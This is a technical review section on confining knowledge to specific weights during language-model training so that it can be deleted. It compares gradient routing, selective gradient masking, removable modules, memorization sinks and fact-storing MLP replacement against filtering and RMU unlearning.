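If deletion fails because a model spreads its knowledge over many weights, knowledge should be easier to delete when training confines it to one place. Several groups have tested this by choosing which weights can learn from which text, then deleting the weights that learned from the unwanted text. Most confined whole subjects, such as biology, rather than single facts.

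These experiments usually compare the resulting model with two others. One is trained on the subject in the ordinary way and then modified with an unlearning method, usually RMU. The other is trained on text with the subject filtered out, so it indicates how a model behaves without training on the subject.

### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, every document can change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, restricted this by multiplying the learning signal by a mask. If $h$ is a layer's output and $L$ is the loss on a document, the training algorithm replaces $\partial L/\partial h$ with

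$$m \odot \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}$$

The mask $m$ has one number for each neuron, and the experimenter can choose a different mask for each document or token. A value of 1 leaves learning unchanged, and 0 blocks the learning signal through that neuron. All neurons still contribute to predicting the text.

Cloud and colleagues tested this on a model with 28 million weights that learned from simple children's stories. They wanted to remove what it learned from stories that mention forests, trees or woodlands, which made up 20% of the data. The method has three steps:

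1. *Expand.* Add new neurons to chosen layers.
2. *Route.* Train the model from scratch. On selected tokens in the labelled forest stories, reduce or block learning in the original neurons of those layers, so that the new neurons do most of it. Other stories train the whole network normally.
3. *Ablate.* Delete the new neurons, then train briefly on other stories to repair the damage.

The method also removed much of what the model learned from unlabelled forest stories, an effect Cloud and colleagues call *absorption*. Training on the labelled stories creates features in the new neurons that are useful for any forest story. These neurons are also active on unlabelled forest stories, where they reduce the prediction error and so leave less for the other neurons to learn. For example, if the new neurons raise the probability of the right word, "oak", from 0.2 to 0.9, the learning signal for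 that word's logit (1 minus its probability) shrinks from 0.8 to 0.1.

A comparison with another modular method supports this explanation. That method switched off its forest-story module whenever a story had no label, so the module could not reduce the error on those stories. Deleting the module removed the knowledge only when every forest story had a label.

When some labels were missing, gradient routing raised the loss on forest stories more than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 of those stories. With complete labels, filtering was the most robust, and gradient routing was no more robust than RMU after correcting for the general damage it caused.

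A test on a model with 700 million weights gave a less clear result. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on general text, so the rest of the network depended on them. After some retraining on general text, and then on two biology documents, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on general text. The larger remaining loss on biology is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed, because the model had received much more retraining on general text.

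### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version that masks the updates to the weights themselves. It reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons for the unwanted subject and treats three kinds of text differently:

- **Text labelled as the unwanted subject** uses the whole network but changes only the reserved weights.
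- **Text labelled as something else** trains the other weights with the reserved ones set to zero, so the network learns to work without them.
- **Unlabelled text** trains everything normally.

They first trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of what the model could learn from the unlabelled text had leaked into the other weights. Leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights.

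Spanish updates to the reserved weights, measured as they would be without masking, were much larger than English ones, as absorption predicts. But the other weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so the size of an update doesn't show how much Spanish those weights learn.

The second experiment trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. The topic labels came from Wikipedia's own classifier, which makes mistakes. The table expresses each loss as the share of training compute that an ordinary model could give up and still reach the same loss. A high figure for biology means strong removal, and a negative figure means better performance than the ordinary model. The last column shows how much biology text the model needed to get back to the ordinary model's level.

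| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Other topics | Biology tokens to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Filtering out related sciences too | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million |

After RMU, an ordinarily trained model needed 13 million tokens to relearn biology. The masked model needed seven times as many, about the same as models that had never trained on articles labelled as biology. Some of this resistance to relearning may come from a general loss of ability. When Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with filtered models of equal general ability, its later relearning matched that of the model with only biology filtered out.

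However, the relearning test used the strictly masked model, which had never learned much biology. Even before the deletion, it predicted biology text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. Its resistance to relearning is therefore weak evidence that concentrated knowledge is easier to delete, because there was little knowledge to concentrate. A version with looser masking was a better test, because it had learned a good deal of biology and then lost most of it. It lost 30% on biology before the deletion and 88% after it, with almost no harm to other subjects.

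### Removable modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models that know a restricted subject until its module is removed. Their method, GRAM, gives each restricted subject a module made of small MLPs, one beside the main MLP in every layer. In their main test, text on virology always trained the virology module, and half of the time it also trained the rest of the network. They sometimes switched on a random module for general text, so that the main network learned to work with or without it.

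They did this for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp in a model with 800 million weights. With a subject's module on, the model predicted text on that subject about as well as a model trained on it. With the module off, it did about as badly as a model that had never been trained on the subject, and was about as hard to retrain on it. An ordinary model relearned the subject more easily after unlearning. Because the full model had learned the subjects, this is the strongest evidence here that where knowledge is stored affects how well it can be deleted.

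The retraining used only 512 passages per subject, or about half a million tokens. Roland and colleagues expect partial recovery with much more data or compute, even in filtered models.

Both methods have to be used during pretraining. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move hazardous knowledge within mixture-of-experts models that had already finished pretraining. Their method, REX, copies the experts that the model uses more for hazardous text than for general text, and weakens the originals. During further training, hazardous text changes only the copies, and general text changes only the originals. REX then deletes the copies. Some of the knowledge remains in the original experts and in parts of the model that this training doesn't change, so the researchers finish with a light round of RMU.

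In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, this lowered the score on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, from 83.2% to 32.4%, where guessing would give 25%. After fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of standard data, the score rose to 42.8%. With RMU, the best competing method, it rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. But REX's procedure puts the removable experts back before the fine-tuning and deletes them again afterwards, so they can absorb knowledge that would otherwise return to the rest of the network. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the removal would hold if someone fine-tuned the released model without those experts.

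### Memorized text and general ability

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, studied why memorized passages are hard to remove from ordinary models. They trained one model on 20,000 simple stories plus 100 stories repeated 128 times each, and another whose repeated stories had random strings of tokens attached. They then used two existing methods to find the neurons responsible for the memorized text and switched those neurons off. Both methods harmed the model more when the memorized text was natural. The gentler method removed random strings well but natural text poorly.

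A model can memorize a story partly by reusing its general knowledge of language and stories, but a random string offers little to reuse. Ghosal and colleagues prove that in a simplified linear network, gradient descent does not reach the solution that keeps memorization separate. Two later studies are consistent with this account. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that memorization and general learning emerge at about the same time in early pretraining. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026), changing a single layer removed memorized noisy examples without harming performance on structured data.

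Ghosal and colleagues also tried a strict form of gradient masking, in which repeated stories changed only the memorization neurons and all other stories changed only the general neurons. The model learned more slowly because its general neurons could learn nothing from the repeated stories. Switching off the memorization neurons also did more harm as training went on, because the general neurons had always trained with them active and had adapted to them. This adaptation may also explain why the model got worse at general text in the virology test. Selective gradient masking counters the problem by setting the reserved weights to zero during part of the training.

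Their own method, memorization sinks, trains 70% of the MLP neurons, the shared neurons, on every document. Each document also activates its own fixed subset of the remaining 30%, the pool. Training on many documents reinforces general lessons in the shared neurons but overwrites the exact wording of any one document. The pool neurons are active less often, so the wording survives in them, and there is less pressure on the shared neurons to relearn it.

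In the small model, switching off the whole pool raised the loss on the repeated stories from almost zero to about two-thirds of its level in a model that had not memorized them. General performance stayed close to that of a model trained the ordinary way. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, trained mostly on web text, the method closed at least half of the gap between repeated and unseen stories. The shared neurons may therefore still hold much of the memorized text. The method also depends on recognizing each repetition of a document. It still worked with errors in 10% of cases, but much less well with errors in 50%. Ghosal and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could extract the remaining text.

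### Replacing a whole block

In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) calculated the weights of an MLP that stores a given list of facts, rather than controlling where a model learns them. The calculation has two parts.

The first part gives every answer a short code. Let $v_j$ be the output direction for answer $j$, and let $u_i$ be an output for which answer $i$ scores highest. The code is $c_i = D^{\top}u_i$, where $D$ is a random matrix with only $m$ columns. The MLP's last step multiplies the code by $D$, so answer $j$ gets the score

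$$v_j \cdot D c_i = (D^{\top}v_j)\cdot(D^{\top}u_i) \approx v_j \cdot u_i$$

up to a constant factor. Random projections nearly preserve such products, so $m$ only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of answers. Answers whose directions lie close together need longer codes.

The second part finds weights that turn each key $k$ into the right code. One entry of the code has the form

$$\sum_r \sigma(g_r \cdot k)\,(a_r \cdot k)$$

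where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. With the vectors $g_r$ chosen at random, this expression is linear in the unknown vectors $a_r$. Storing $F$ facts therefore means solving $F$ linear equations for each entry, which is normally possible if there are at least $F$ unknowns.

The MLP needs about $2mF$ weights. This number grows in proportion to $F \log F$, the slowest growth possible if each weight holds a fixed number of bits. In experiments, the MLP needed 5 to 150 times fewer weights than an earlier construction by Nichani and colleagues, but MLPs trained by gradient descent needed about 20 times fewer than this one.

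Dugan and colleagues then put fact-storing MLPs into one-layer transformers. They removed the connections that let information bypass the MLP and fixed some of the attention matrices, which could otherwise have stored facts. In a test on sentences about books and their authors, they replaced one trained MLP with another that held different facts. Without further training, the transformer gave the new facts more than 99% of the time, and its loss on other words rose by less than about 3%.

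Garcia, Liu and colleagues (*MLPs are Hebbians*, 2026) compared MLP replacement with ordinary editing. When they changed 10% of the facts, replacement scored 0.999 on a combined measure of success, paraphrases and preservation of other facts, while AlphaEdit, the best of the other methods, scored 0.550. The comparison favours replacement because the experimenters build the new MLP from a complete list of the facts it should hold. Nobody has such a list for a pretrained language model, whose facts may also be spread over many layers.

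Each fact is spread across the block, so changing one answer in the linear equations generally changes many weights. Replacement works because the block contains all the relevant facts and the rest of the network contains none. A fact can therefore occupy many weights and still be easy to replace, as long as the experimenter knows which part of the network contains all of it.

### Scale, shared knowledge and inference

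Subjects such as biology don't have such a clear boundary. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) argues that hazardous knowledge shares vocabulary, concepts and causal structure with harmless expertise. Lee and colleagues therefore train models to associate hazardous answers with a special marker instead of removing the knowledge. Removing a subject can harm others that draw on it, as the losses in medicine, chemistry and environmental science after selective gradient masking show. No one has shown that confinement avoids this harm for knowledge that general abilities depend on.

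It is also unclear how these methods behave in frontier models, though the trends so far are favourable. Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, and the gap on removed subjects between filtered models and models trained on all the data widened with size. GRAM's results stayed close to those of the filtered models. But larger models may also be better at inferring missing knowledge from what remains.

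Even small models can partly make up for missing text. In another experiment, Roland and colleagues removed categories of children's stories. On one removed category, a filtered model still performed as well as an ordinary model trained with 65% of the compute, and GRAM performed as well as one trained with 61%. The filtered model had presumably learned most of what it needed from other stories. Someone can also put removed information in the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to this.

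Prediction loss and multiple-choice scores don't show whether a model can deduce a particular deleted fact. The invented families used in research on deep unlearning would allow a direct test. An experimenter could confine one family relationship to a removable module, train the rest of the network on relationships that imply it, and then delete the module. If the model could still answer questions about the deleted relationship, but failed when the supporting relationships were missing too, it would be inferring the answer rather than recalling a leftover copy.
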